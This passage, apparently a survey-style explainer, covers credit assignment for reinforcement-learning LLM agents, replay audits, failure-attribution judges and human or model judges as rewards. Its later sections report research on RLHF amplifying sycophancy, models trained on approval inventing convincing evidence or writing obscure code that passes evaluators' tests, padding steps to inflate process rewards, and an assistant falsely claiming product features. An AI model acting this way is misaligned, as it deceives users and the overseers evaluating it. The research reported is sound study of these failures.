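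The comparison uses the same rollouts as GRPO and adds less than 0.002% to the training time, but it works only when states recur. If no other rollout reaches a state, the method has nothing to compare the action with and falls back to GRPO. States often recur in a shop with a few kinds of page, but two release agents will almost never have read and written exactly the same things. The company could match rollouts on something coarser, such as "tests passed, incident record not yet searched", but it would then be comparing agents with different notes and evidence.

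*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) loosens the matching for agents that search for information, treating two searches as the same if they return largely the same documents. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that mattered. A cited turn gets extra credit in a successful rollout, unless failed rollouts also cite that kind of turn. If at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite that kind of turn, its penalty in the failed rollouts grows. Without these cross-checks, the model could earn extra credit by citing every turn.

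On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require long chains of searches, Self-Credit beat the best competing method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-weight model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-weight model. The test has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a trajectory. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) made the idea prominent in mathematics, using people's judgements of single steps in a solution. These labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to produce them automatically.

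Math-Shepherd, as Zhang describes it, samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. This is the same calculation VinePPO uses, but done in advance to create training data. OmegaPRM reduces the work with a divide-and-conquer search. If most continuations from the middle of a solution still succeed, the first serious mistake probably comes later. By repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, a trainer can narrow down the mistake's location in a sixteen-step solution in about four checks.

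Once trained, the model scores steps without further continuations, which moves computation from each round of reinforcement learning to the preparation beforehand. What the scores mean depends on the model. Some models estimate the chance of success from a given point, as a critic does, and the differences between their scores measure progress. Others score whether a step is correct, but a correct step may contribute nothing, for example when the release agent accurately restates the size of the table.

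If a trainer adds up the step scores, a model can raise its reward by writing many safe, pointless steps. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, where the 0.1 marks a serious error. Ten more harmless steps at 0.9 each would raise the total from 1.9 to 10.9. A method called PURE uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of their sum, so the extra steps would leave the solution's score at 0.1.

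An agent's steps are harder to label because each continuation requires a working environment. AgentPRM therefore trains its step scorer largely on the scorer's own predictions, adjusting each one towards the reward received plus the prediction for the next step. According to Zhang, this needed an eighth of the samples that labelling by continuations did, but an error in a later prediction can spread to earlier ones.

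### Credit in hindsight

Once the result is known, some earlier actions look more likely than they did at the time. Hindsight credit assignment (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) uses this by comparing π(a | s), the probability of an action under the policy, with h(a | s, success), its probability among the rollouts that went on to succeed.

Suppose that at some point in its investigation the release agent searches the incident record 60% of the time. It succeeds in 70% of the rollouts where it searches and in 20% of those where it doesn't, so its overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%. Of the successful rollouts, 0.42 / 0.50 = 84% include the search. The search is therefore 84 / 60 = 1.4 times as likely in hindsight. By Bayes' rule, this ratio always equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it:

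h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here 0.7 / 0.5 is also 1.4, which exceeds 1 by 0.4. Multiplying that excess by the value, 0.5, gives the advantage, 0.2. The hard part is finding h. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that the original method trains an auxiliary model for this, covering every action the agent could take. For a language model, that means every text it could write.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own model to assign credit. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful result to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. This takes one more pass over the existing rollout, without generating new text, and accounts for about 8.3% of the training time. On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO finished in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

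However, *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, October 2026) points out that HCAPO takes a shortcut by dividing an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability in the same rollout, not by the action's original probability. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.95 both before and after the model sees the result, while a decisive one goes from 0.30 to 0.60. The correct ratios are 1 and 2. HCAPO divides both hindsight probabilities by their average, 0.775, and gets 1.23 for the routine action and 0.77 for the decisive one, so it ranks them in the wrong order. RELACE scores each action with and without the result and uses the actual ratio. It then compares actions from matching states, as GiGPO does.

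Both methods multiply the hindsight score by the reward, so when failure earns 0, the score can't help find the mistake in a failed rollout. The product would be 0 for every step of the release agent's failed attempt, including the faulty conclusion. RELACE can still penalise a step if other rollouts did better from the same state. Both methods also rely on the model's estimate of what a successful attempt looks like, which Tan and colleagues expect to be less precise in small models. To test whether such scores identify the steps that caused a result, researchers have to rerun the steps.

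### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

Suppose the release agent succeeds 20% of the time with no investigation, 30% if it only tries the migration, 60% if it only searches the incident record, and 90% if it does both. If the trial comes first, it adds 10 percentage points and the search adds 60. If the search comes first, it adds 40 and the trial adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives the trial 20 points of credit and the search 50, which add up to the 70 points gained. This method gives equal credit to steps that contribute equally and no credit to a step that never makes a difference.

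The number of combinations doubles with each step, from 64 for six steps to about 18 billion billion for 64 steps. Practical methods such as SCAR, which divides credit among segments of a response, therefore estimate the average from a sample of combinations. It can also be unclear what it means to remove a step from the middle of a trajectory. If later turns quote the incident report, the trajectory no longer makes sense without the search that found it. The method is better suited to separate contributors, and SHARP applies it to teams of agents. Zhang reports that SHARP improved on multi-agent baselines by an average of 14.1% and on single-agent baselines by an average of 23.7%.

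### Measured gains on ALFWorld and WebShop

Researchers have compared many of these methods on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The step limit is 50 in ALFWorld and usually 15 in WebShop. The table shows published success rates for the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Method | Source of step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
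|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learned critic | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | None | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | Matching states | 86.7% | 65.0 or 67.4% |
| HCAPO | Hindsight | 87.0% | 68.5% |
| RELACE | Hindsight and matching states | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| GACA | Matching states, weighted by surprise | 96.9% | 81.0% |

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) introduces GACA, which combines GRPO's credit for the whole rollout with GiGPO's credit for each step. It gives the step credit more weight when the model assigned its own response a low probability. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% with GRPO, 80.4% with PPO, 91.4% with HCAPO and 98.2% with GACA. PPO's critic therefore seems to have been slightly better than no step credit for this model, but worse than none for the small one.

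Finer credit almost certainly helps on these tasks, but by less than the table suggests. The cleanest published comparison is GiGPO against GRPO on ALFWorld, because both methods used the same rollouts and almost the same computing time. GiGPO led by 14 points. HCAPO copied GRPO's score from the GiGPO paper and matched that paper's settings, but spent extra time on hindsight scoring. Its 0.3-point lead over GiGPO is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

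The autumn results also use scores from other papers, whose training set-ups differ. GiGPO's ALFWorld score, for example, is 86.7% in the original paper, 90.9% in the comparison that Chakrabarti and Indurthi use, and 93.3% in a version with an updated framework and a longer history. That range of almost seven points is wider than RELACE's reported lead over GiGPO.

GACA's internal tests better show what the credit method contributed, because they kept the rest of the training the same. With credit for whole rollouts only, the small model reached 85.9% on ALFWorld, already 13 points above the published GRPO score. Step credit alone reached 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%. Weighting each step by surprise raised this to 96.9%. About 11 of the 24 points between GACA and published GRPO therefore come from finer credit, and the rest from other differences, such as longer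 training. Each result comes from a single trained model, at the point in training where it scored best. The full method scored 96.1% at the end of training, so choosing the best point added little to its score.

A way of choosing steps can also seem reasonable and still do harm. When the GACA researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each rollout, success fell to 88.5%, below the fixed mixture. In *GraphOPD*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related method in which a teacher model gives extra guidance on selected steps. On ALFWorld, with everything else the same, choosing steps at random worked better by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points than choosing those where teacher and student disagree most, as many researchers do.

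Such matched tests are less common than they should be. Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, 39 tested the effect of their credit method separately, but only 19 gave the competing methods the same model, data and budget, and only 10 repeated the training to measure chance variation. Zhang also found no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of computing time is better used for finer credit or for more rollouts with uniform credit. He expects finer credit to help more as tasks get longer. Results on ALFWorld and WebShop can't show whether he is right about the longest tasks, because agents typically finish a task there in 5 to 20 turns, while a software-engineering agent may need a hundred.

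## Testing whether credit scores find the decisions that mattered

A credit method can raise an agent's success rate without finding the steps that mattered, so its scores need a separate test. Such a test requires a definition of the right score and a way to measure it.

### The difference an action makes

The survey by Chenchen Zhang defines credit as the difference in expected outcome between the action an agent took and an alternative, when both start from the same state:

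Δ = E[R after action a in state z] − E[R after action a′ in state z]

Here R is the final reward, a is the action taken and a′ is the alternative. The state z includes everything that affects what follows, such as files and databases, whether or not the log records it. After either action, the same agent continues to the end.

How much a decision mattered depends on the alternative. In the earlier example, the release agent succeeded 70% of the time if it searched the incident record at a certain point and 20% of the time if it didn't. The search is worth +0.5 compared with not searching and +0.2 compared with the agent's usual mixture of the two, which is the advantage calculated earlier. If asking an experienced engineer would have led to success 90% of the time, the search is worth −0.2 compared with asking.

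Credit for a decision also depends on what the agent tends to do later. If it nearly always gets another chance to search three turns later, and takes it, skipping the search now reduces the expected reward only slightly.

### What restoring the state adds to a log

Zhang proves that a researcher can measure this difference by executed replay. The researcher restores the state before the step, continues from both the original action and the alternative, and compares the results. If both branches use the same later policy, scoring rule and sources of randomness, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the credit.

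A log may not even reveal whether the credit is positive or negative. Zhang's proof uses a hidden coin. In the release agent's case, suppose the agent releases when a coin lands heads and holds when it lands tails, but the log doesn't record the coin. The reward is always 1. The table shows two possible worlds that fit this log.

| Coin | Action in the log | Reward in the log | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
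|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Release | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Hold | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, releasing always earns 1 and holding earns 1 only on tails, so releasing is better by 0.5 on average. In world B, holding always earns 1 and releasing earns 1 only on heads, so releasing is worse by 0.5 on average. Both worlds produce the same log, so a researcher can't distinguish them by collecting more data of the same kind, but can by replaying a run. The researcher restores a run in which the coin came up heads, makes the agent hold, and checks whether the reward is 0, as in world A, or 1, as in world B.

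The engineer who heard from the payments team about busy weeks was like someone who sees the coin. A language model's choices are easier to analyse, because they depend only on the text in its context and on random sampling. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a log of all that text can identify credit, provided the environment behaves the same way when rerun and the agent sometimes takes each of the actions being compared. The proof doesn't apply if the agent's software drops part of the context without recording what it dropped. At some steps the agent also never takes the alternative, so the researcher has to force it.

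Replay also introduces errors, because feeding a saved conversation back into a model doesn't restore the model's exact internal state. Zhang therefore recommends running the same branch several times to see how much the results differ by chance.

### An audit with 27,520 continuations

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) measured how consistent replay's results were before using it to test credit scores. The audit covered four turns from each of 43 ALFWorld trajectories, 172 turns in total. At each turn, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model continued 16 times from the original action and 16 times from each of four alternatives. Zhang ran the whole procedure twice with different random seeds, producing two independent banks with 27,520 continuations in total.

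The credit for a turn was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives. Across the 172 turns, the Pearson correlation between the two banks' credits, which uses their sizes, was 0.736. The Spearman correlation, which uses their ranks, was only 0.330. With a single continuation per action in the first bank, both correlations were 0.236, so the extra continuations improved agreement on size much more than on order.

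This pattern probably arises because most turns made little difference. If a dozen turns have large effects and the rest have almost none, both banks will pick out the dozen, which will dominate the correlation of sizes, and the order of the other 160 will be mostly chance. The order was more stable within single trajectories, where 103 of 150 pairs of turns, excluding ties, were ranked the same way with both banks.

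Sixteen continuations are also too few to measure one turn's credit precisely. If an agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the credit is √(0.25/16 + 0.25/64), or 0.14. In the audit, the credit was distinguishable from zero at only 3 of the 172 turns. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 980 continuations per action, or 4,900 per turn, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

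Haiyue Zhang then compared two credit scores with replay, using an earlier and larger set of turns with three continuations per action. One was a hindsight score adapted from HCAPO, and the other came from a Qwen model with 72 billion weights that judged each step as harmful, neutral or helpful. The judge's scores had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the replay results, small but unlikely to be due to chance. The hindsight score's correlation was 0.019, indistinguishable from zero. Because replay with three continuations is very noisy, even a perfect score would have shown a weak correlation.

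### Choosing the step and choosing the action

The audit's other test was whether a score could help rescue a failed run. For each of 30 failures, the audit used a score to pick one of the four turns. It then used the first bank of continuations to find which alternative had worked best at that turn, and the second bank to measure how often that alternative succeeded. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with intervals adjusted for the number of comparisons.

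| How the turn was chosen | Gain over repeating the original action there | Gain over a random turn |
|---|---|---|
| Model's lowest confidence in its action | 8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest hindsight score | 8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest score from the judge | 5.00 (−0.2 to 13.5) | 3.54 (0.0 to 9.0) |
| At random | 3.13 (−1.7 to 11.7) | |

The test needs to compare changing the action with repeating the original one, because a repeated run might succeed by luck. The gain of 8.54 points over repeating the action shows that changing it helped. It doesn't show that the score chose a good turn, because picking the best of four tested alternatives could also help at a random turn. The gain over a random turn isolates the effect of choosing the turn, but 30 failures were too few to establish whether that gain is real, and the data are compatible with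 anything from a small loss to an advantage of 13 points.

The confidence and hindsight scores chose the same turn in 23 of the 30 failures, so their identical rows don't confirm each other either. The model's confidence can be measured without knowing the outcome, so this test gives no sign that hindsight added anything, although it can't rule out that it did.

### Training without correct rankings

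A score can rank steps wrongly and still train an agent well, because adding the same number to the credit of every action at a step leaves the average update unchanged, just as subtracting a baseline from a reward does. Suppose searching has a credit of +0.2 and not searching has −0.3, while at the final decision holding has +0.8 and releasing has −0.2. Adding 1 to both credits at the search step makes them +1.2 and +0.7. Searching now appears to matter more than holding, and even not searching has a large positive credit.

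*The Trace Is the State* (2026) notes that, for teams of agents too, such shifts preserve the order of the alternatives at one decision but affect comparisons between decisions. Haiyue Zhang accordingly treats usefulness in training as a separate question from correct ranking. A short training run in the audit compared scores that used hindsight with scores that didn't. After six updates, the two versions solved 70 and 72 of 128 tasks, both down from 77. Only 7 of the 96 groups of rollouts in the hindsight version had any variation in reward, so it had little to learn from.

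Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained models to test whether it matters which steps receive credit. For each seed, they collected one batch of rollouts on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on that batch, distributing the credit differently for each copy. Before training, the model averaged 0.522 on new tasks. Spreading the credit evenly over all turns raised this to 0.563. Concentrating it on the turns where the database had moved towards the correct result gave 0.510, and concentrating it on random turns gave 0.513.

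Their explanation is that the checker detects only changes to the database. In 98% of rollouts, all the measured progress occurred in one turn, usually the final update to an order. To succeed, the agent also had to look up the customer, the order and the product, but those turns received no credit. The release agent would have the same problem if the company credited only the release, because the agent would learn nothing about how to investigate.

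In a separate experiment with a fixed total amount of credit, a model did 4.8 percentage points worse when one turn received all the credit than when all turns shared it. The gap was 1.7 points when the credit was shared among every turn visible to the checker, and it disappeared when the credit was shared among every tool call.

Placement can still matter, since shuffling the step weights lowered success in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, as described earlier. In that method, most steps got between 62% and 90% of their weight from step credit and the rest from credit for the whole rollout, so shuffling didn't leave any step without credit. The main comparison by Zhou and colleagues also covers only one update and uses a crude measure of progress. A reasonable reading is that a good score can help once every necessary step gets some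 credit, but a developer should always compare it with a shuffled version.

### Tests with planted effects

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tested a replay tool on small simulated agents whose causes of failure were known, because real agents provide no known causes to check against. The tool returns to a step, lets the same agent decide again, and continues the run from there many times to measure how often the failure recurs.

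Having an agent decide again at one step also makes it redo every later step. An irrelevant early step can seem important because restarting there gives the agent another chance at the decision that mattered. To correct for this, Shah's tool picks the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome. In a simulated three-step agent whose middle step determined the result, the tool correctly picked that step.

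That rule can pick a different step from the credit defined above. In the release agent's failed rollout from the previous section, restarting before each of the four steps leads to success 50%, 55%, 15% and 20% of the time. With enough reruns, the rule picks the release, because the agent could still have held the change at that point. The largest loss of value, from 55% to 15%, came earlier, when the agent concluded that the migration would take seven minutes. An engineer adding a last safeguard needs to know about the release, but correcting the agent's reasoning requires knowing about that earlier conclusion.

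Shah's other test had a failure that occurred only if two steps both went wrong. Each did so 30% of the time when the agent decided again. Keeping both mistakes makes failure certain, and redoing both steps reduces it to 0.3² = 9%, so together they account for 0.91. The Shapley value of each is

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistaken steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step, for a total of 0.909. Redoing one step at a time overstates the total, because restarting at the earlier mistake lowers the failure rate by 0.91 and restarting at the later one lowers it by 0.70, which adds up to 1.61.

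These tests show that the calculation works when the simulated agent matches its assumptions, but not how many reruns a real agent with dozens of steps would need. Shah's demonstrations also use imitation tools, because nobody can issue a real refund and then restore the earlier state.

Other tools use looser definitions of a cause. *DoVer* (2025) changes a suspected mistake and reruns the task, which turned 18 to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of research tasks. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of three proposed corrections turns failure into success. This test can flag harmless steps when results vary by chance. If every rerun had a 20% chance of success whatever the correction, 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of steps would count as responsible. On three of its four benchmarks, *CausalFlow* also had a model predict the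 result of the correction instead of having the agent carry it out.

### How often judges name the failing step

Asking a model to read the log and identify the mistake takes much less compute than replay. The Who&When benchmark, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), tests this on failed runs by teams of agents. People marked the earliest mistake that led to each failure, and the best accuracy at identifying that exact step was 14.2%.

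Newer models do better but are still often wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models named the right step in 43 to 52% of short runs (9 steps on average) and 25 to 39% of long ones (29 steps on average). The long-run figures correspond to 7 to 11 correct answers out of 28, so the differences between models mean little. Many wrong answers are close to the right step. A search method called *FALAT* (2026) named the exact step in at most 29.1% of the long runs, but came within five steps in up to 53.4%.

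The internal activations of some small models contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The classifier identified the failing step in 47.6% of short runs, while the best of three prompting methods identified it in 14.3% using the same model. The classifier had learned from runs with the failing step marked, but the prompted model had not.

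The labels are another difficulty. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up. They defined the decisive step as the first database change that made the correct result unreachable, and checked this by replay. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. In the others, the step labelled as decisive is by convention the one where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. On three sets of these runs, always choosing the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67 to 96% of the time.

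Judges scored lower than this rule, partly because they were looking for a different kind of step. On one set, a Mistral model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% when the prompt explained the convention. A judge's accuracy therefore means little without the score of a rule that uses only position and the share of failures that have a decisive step at all. On the short runs in Who&When, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, so the newer models are clearly using the content of the runs.

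### Why judges blame later steps

A judge that reads the whole trajectory also sees the consequences of each step and the final result. He et al. measured how this affects its verdict in 70 runs of an agent that had to find the files relevant to a software bug. They kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only whether it could see later steps. With later steps visible, the judge blamed a later step than it did without them in 59 runs, and the same step in 10. On average, the blame moved by 54% of the length of the run.

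The statistical explanation is collider bias, in which knowing a result makes its independent causes informative about each other. Suppose an early conclusion and a later check each have an independent 50% chance of being faulty, and either fault is enough to cause an outage. Once an outage occurs, the chance that the early conclusion was faulty rises from 50% to 67%. If the judge then sees that the later check was faulty, the chance falls back to 50% because the later fault already explains the outage. Yet the later fault has no bearing on whether the early conclusion was sound. Credit for a step should depend only on the state at that point and on what would follow from each possible action, so seeing one particular continuation can mislead the judge.

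He and colleagues predicted the shift from this reasoning, but part of it could arise simply because the judge picks the steps with the most obvious evidence, which often come later. With the whole run visible, 90% of the judge's verdicts fell on steps that opened or revealed one of the correct files, although only 41% of all steps did so. Among those steps, the judge tended to pick the later ones.

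The shift also appeared with two other judge models. On 23 runs that all three judged, the blame moved later by 39% to 53% of the run. Hiding the later steps from the judge would prevent this, but it would also hide facts the judge could legitimately use, such as an error message showing that a file had been missing all along.

The researchers could not establish which verdicts were closer to the truth. They estimated the effects of 190 steps by replay, using 1,901 continuations over 12.7 hours. About 5% of the effects were significant at the usual threshold, which is the share expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

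## Human and model judges in place of outcomes

When the outcome of a decision never becomes known, arrives too late or costs too much to collect, developers use a judge, a person or model whose assessment serves as the reward. Market prices, which Levy used as targets for forecasters, also substitute for outcomes, as do model judges' verdicts on which steps are to blame. How much a model can learn from any of these depends on how much information they add to what it already has.

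### Labels from experts

In June 2026, Bridgewater and Thinking Machines described how they turned investors' hard-to-explain sense of what is worth reading into labels for six tasks. Three tasks concern relevance, for example whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates. In the other three, the model separates new analysis from boilerplate in documents and emails.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy with prompts that only stated each task. Instructions written by the experts raised this to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% that investors wanted before they would trust a system. Asking for three labels instead of two helped because news of a small share offering, for example, is relevant to finance but uninteresting to a Bridgewater investor. Automatic methods for improving the prompts did not raise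 accuracy further. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT*, the models failed because the correct answers depended on Bridgewater's private workflows, not because the models lacked general financial knowledge.

The first training labels came from outside vendors without investment expertise, and many were wrong. To save the experts' time, the researchers trained a model on these labels, tested it on the same examples and sent the experts only those where its answer differed from the label. If a model can't reproduce an answer from its training data, the example is probably hard or the label wrong. This method finds scattered errors but can miss consistent ones. If the vendors had marked every small share offering as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no expert would have seen those examples.

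The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B with GRPO and made three main changes to the method. Each batch of training examples came from a single task, and the tasks took turns. A different loss function, CISPO, limited the weight of any token whose probability had changed a lot since the model sampled it. The reward also included a penalty for drifting away from a teacher:

r = reward − β × average(log P_student − log P_teacher)

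The advantage was r minus its average, without dividing by the standard deviation. The teacher was an earlier version of the same model. Every 20 steps, the current version became the teacher if its accuracy on separate validation examples had reached a new high.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 73.5% |
| Full recipe | 84.7% |
| Full recipe without taking turns between tasks | 72.2% |
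| Full recipe without CISPO | 74.6% |
| Full recipe without a teacher | 72.4% |
| Full recipe with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% |

The final model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best prompted model and cost 13.8 times less per task. But training on the expert labels with ordinary GRPO produced a model worse than the best prompted one. Removing any one of the three changes brought accuracy back to about that level, so the improvement depended on the training method as well as the labels.

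Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. The study doesn't test whether people who read the selected documents made better investments, so it shows that a company can copy its experts' judgement but not whether that judgement is good. It also doesn't report how often two investors agree with each other, so it's hard to tell how many of the remaining disagreements are the model's mistakes. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service used for the training, and Bridgewater discloses that the pay of the people who prepared the report depends partly on the firm's revenues.

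### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two reports than to give either one a score. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn such choices into rewards, assumes that

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two reports. A developer trains a reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters prefer one report 73% of the time, its reward should be 1 higher than the other's. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

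Raters' preferences are the right information for training a model's tone or clarity, but they are less informative about how often things happen. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that training on comparisons can make a model's accurate probabilities less accurate, even when the judge is always truthful.

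An example shows why. Suppose a change has a 70% chance of a quiet week, a 30% chance of an outage and no chance of a mere slowdown. After the week, a judge sees two of these three descriptions, chosen at random, and picks the one closer to what happened. "Slowdown" beats "outage" after a quiet week, and beats "quiet week" after an outage. It therefore wins half its comparisons, although it never happens. Shi and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry model directly to the probabilities, with the loss

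−ln [p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser))]

In the example, the probabilities that minimise the average loss are 53% for a quiet week, 30% for a slowdown and 17% for an outage. The company releases changes when the outage risk is below 20%, so it would now release a change that it should hold.

Shi and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it mustn't touch. Each push had twelve possible outcomes, depending on friction, delay and small position errors. They ran all 80 combinations of these hidden conditions to get the exact probability of each outcome. A small Qwen model learned these probabilities well, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points in accident risk on unfamiliar layouts. Bradley-Terry training then shifted 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability to outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced.

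More comparisons didn't help because the loss itself rewards the error. Before training, the researchers had calculated that the best solution to the loss would put 37.9 points on results that never occurred. With the same comparisons, a different loss that accounted for the judge's rule kept this figure below 1.5 points.

The distorted model overstated the risk of accidents. With a safety threshold chosen before the comparisons, it wrongly rejected pushes in about 13% of cases, up from 1.7%. A new threshold fixed most of these errors, but choosing one required the true outcomes that the comparisons were meant to replace. The model placed some of the misplaced probability on physically impossible accidents. When the researchers excluded these, it still assigned about 29 points of probability to results that never occurred, but the average harm to decisions was small. The researchers didn't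 test whether the method can also understate risk, as it does in the release example. For an agent that states probabilities, applying a proper scoring rule to real outcomes avoids the problem.

### Agreeable and persuasive answers

Raters' preferences can also be biased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. In the paper's idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

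Suppose a manager wrongly believes a change is safe, and the untrained agent agrees 30% of the time. Raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement earns 0.5 more reward. With β at 1, the agent agrees 41% of the time, and with β at 4, it agrees 76% of the time. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and changed behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose deducting just enough reward for agreement to keep training from making it more frequent. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

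A worse possibility is that a model learns to make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this in an early and influential experiment. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on general votes between chatbots and the other on assessments of arguments about such questions. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes for each program.

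| Task and reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the trained models' answers, though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

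Later work casts doubt on how much this experiment shows about ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious faults in the experiment's code. The software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how plausible its argument sounded.

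Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both models the full story and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two set-ups, although they found the software had also cut about a third of the programming prompts. They accept that rewarding approval can encourage models to mislead people, but think the original results greatly exaggerate the effect.

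The two studies together suggest that a judge's access to the facts matters more than whether the judge is a person or a model. An engineer who reads only the agent's report can reward little more than how convincingly the agent defends its decision. If the engineer also sees the test results and the incident record, they can notice that the agent ignored the locked table.

### Ratings after the consequences

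Even a well-informed rater must guess what will happen next, and the model's answer can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated consequence before they rate the answer.

The main example in the RLHS paper is a shopping assistant that sees the prices and features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. If the assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, a customer who needs 8K may be delighted and rate the conversation highly. Under RLHS, the rater compares two such conversations only after the customer has chosen a product and a simulator has shown whether it meets the requirement, so a false claim no longer leads to a better rating.

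A large Llama model played the customers, the raters and the simulator, and produced 10,000 training comparisons. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants with 200 real people. They scored each decision 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

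| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the consequence, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would see almost no difference between the two assistants. RLHS also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the RLHS model scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings.

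Even with an imperfect simulator, the assistant can't earn a better rating by distorting the facts, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on what the assistant told the customer. But the simulator's errors still affect what the assistant learns. In the shop, it was easy to find out whether a television had 8K resolution. A simulator for the release agent would have to predict whether the migration will lock a table, which is the uncertain part of the decision. If it underestimated this risk, the agent would learn to release too often, even if its reports were honest.

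### Models as judges

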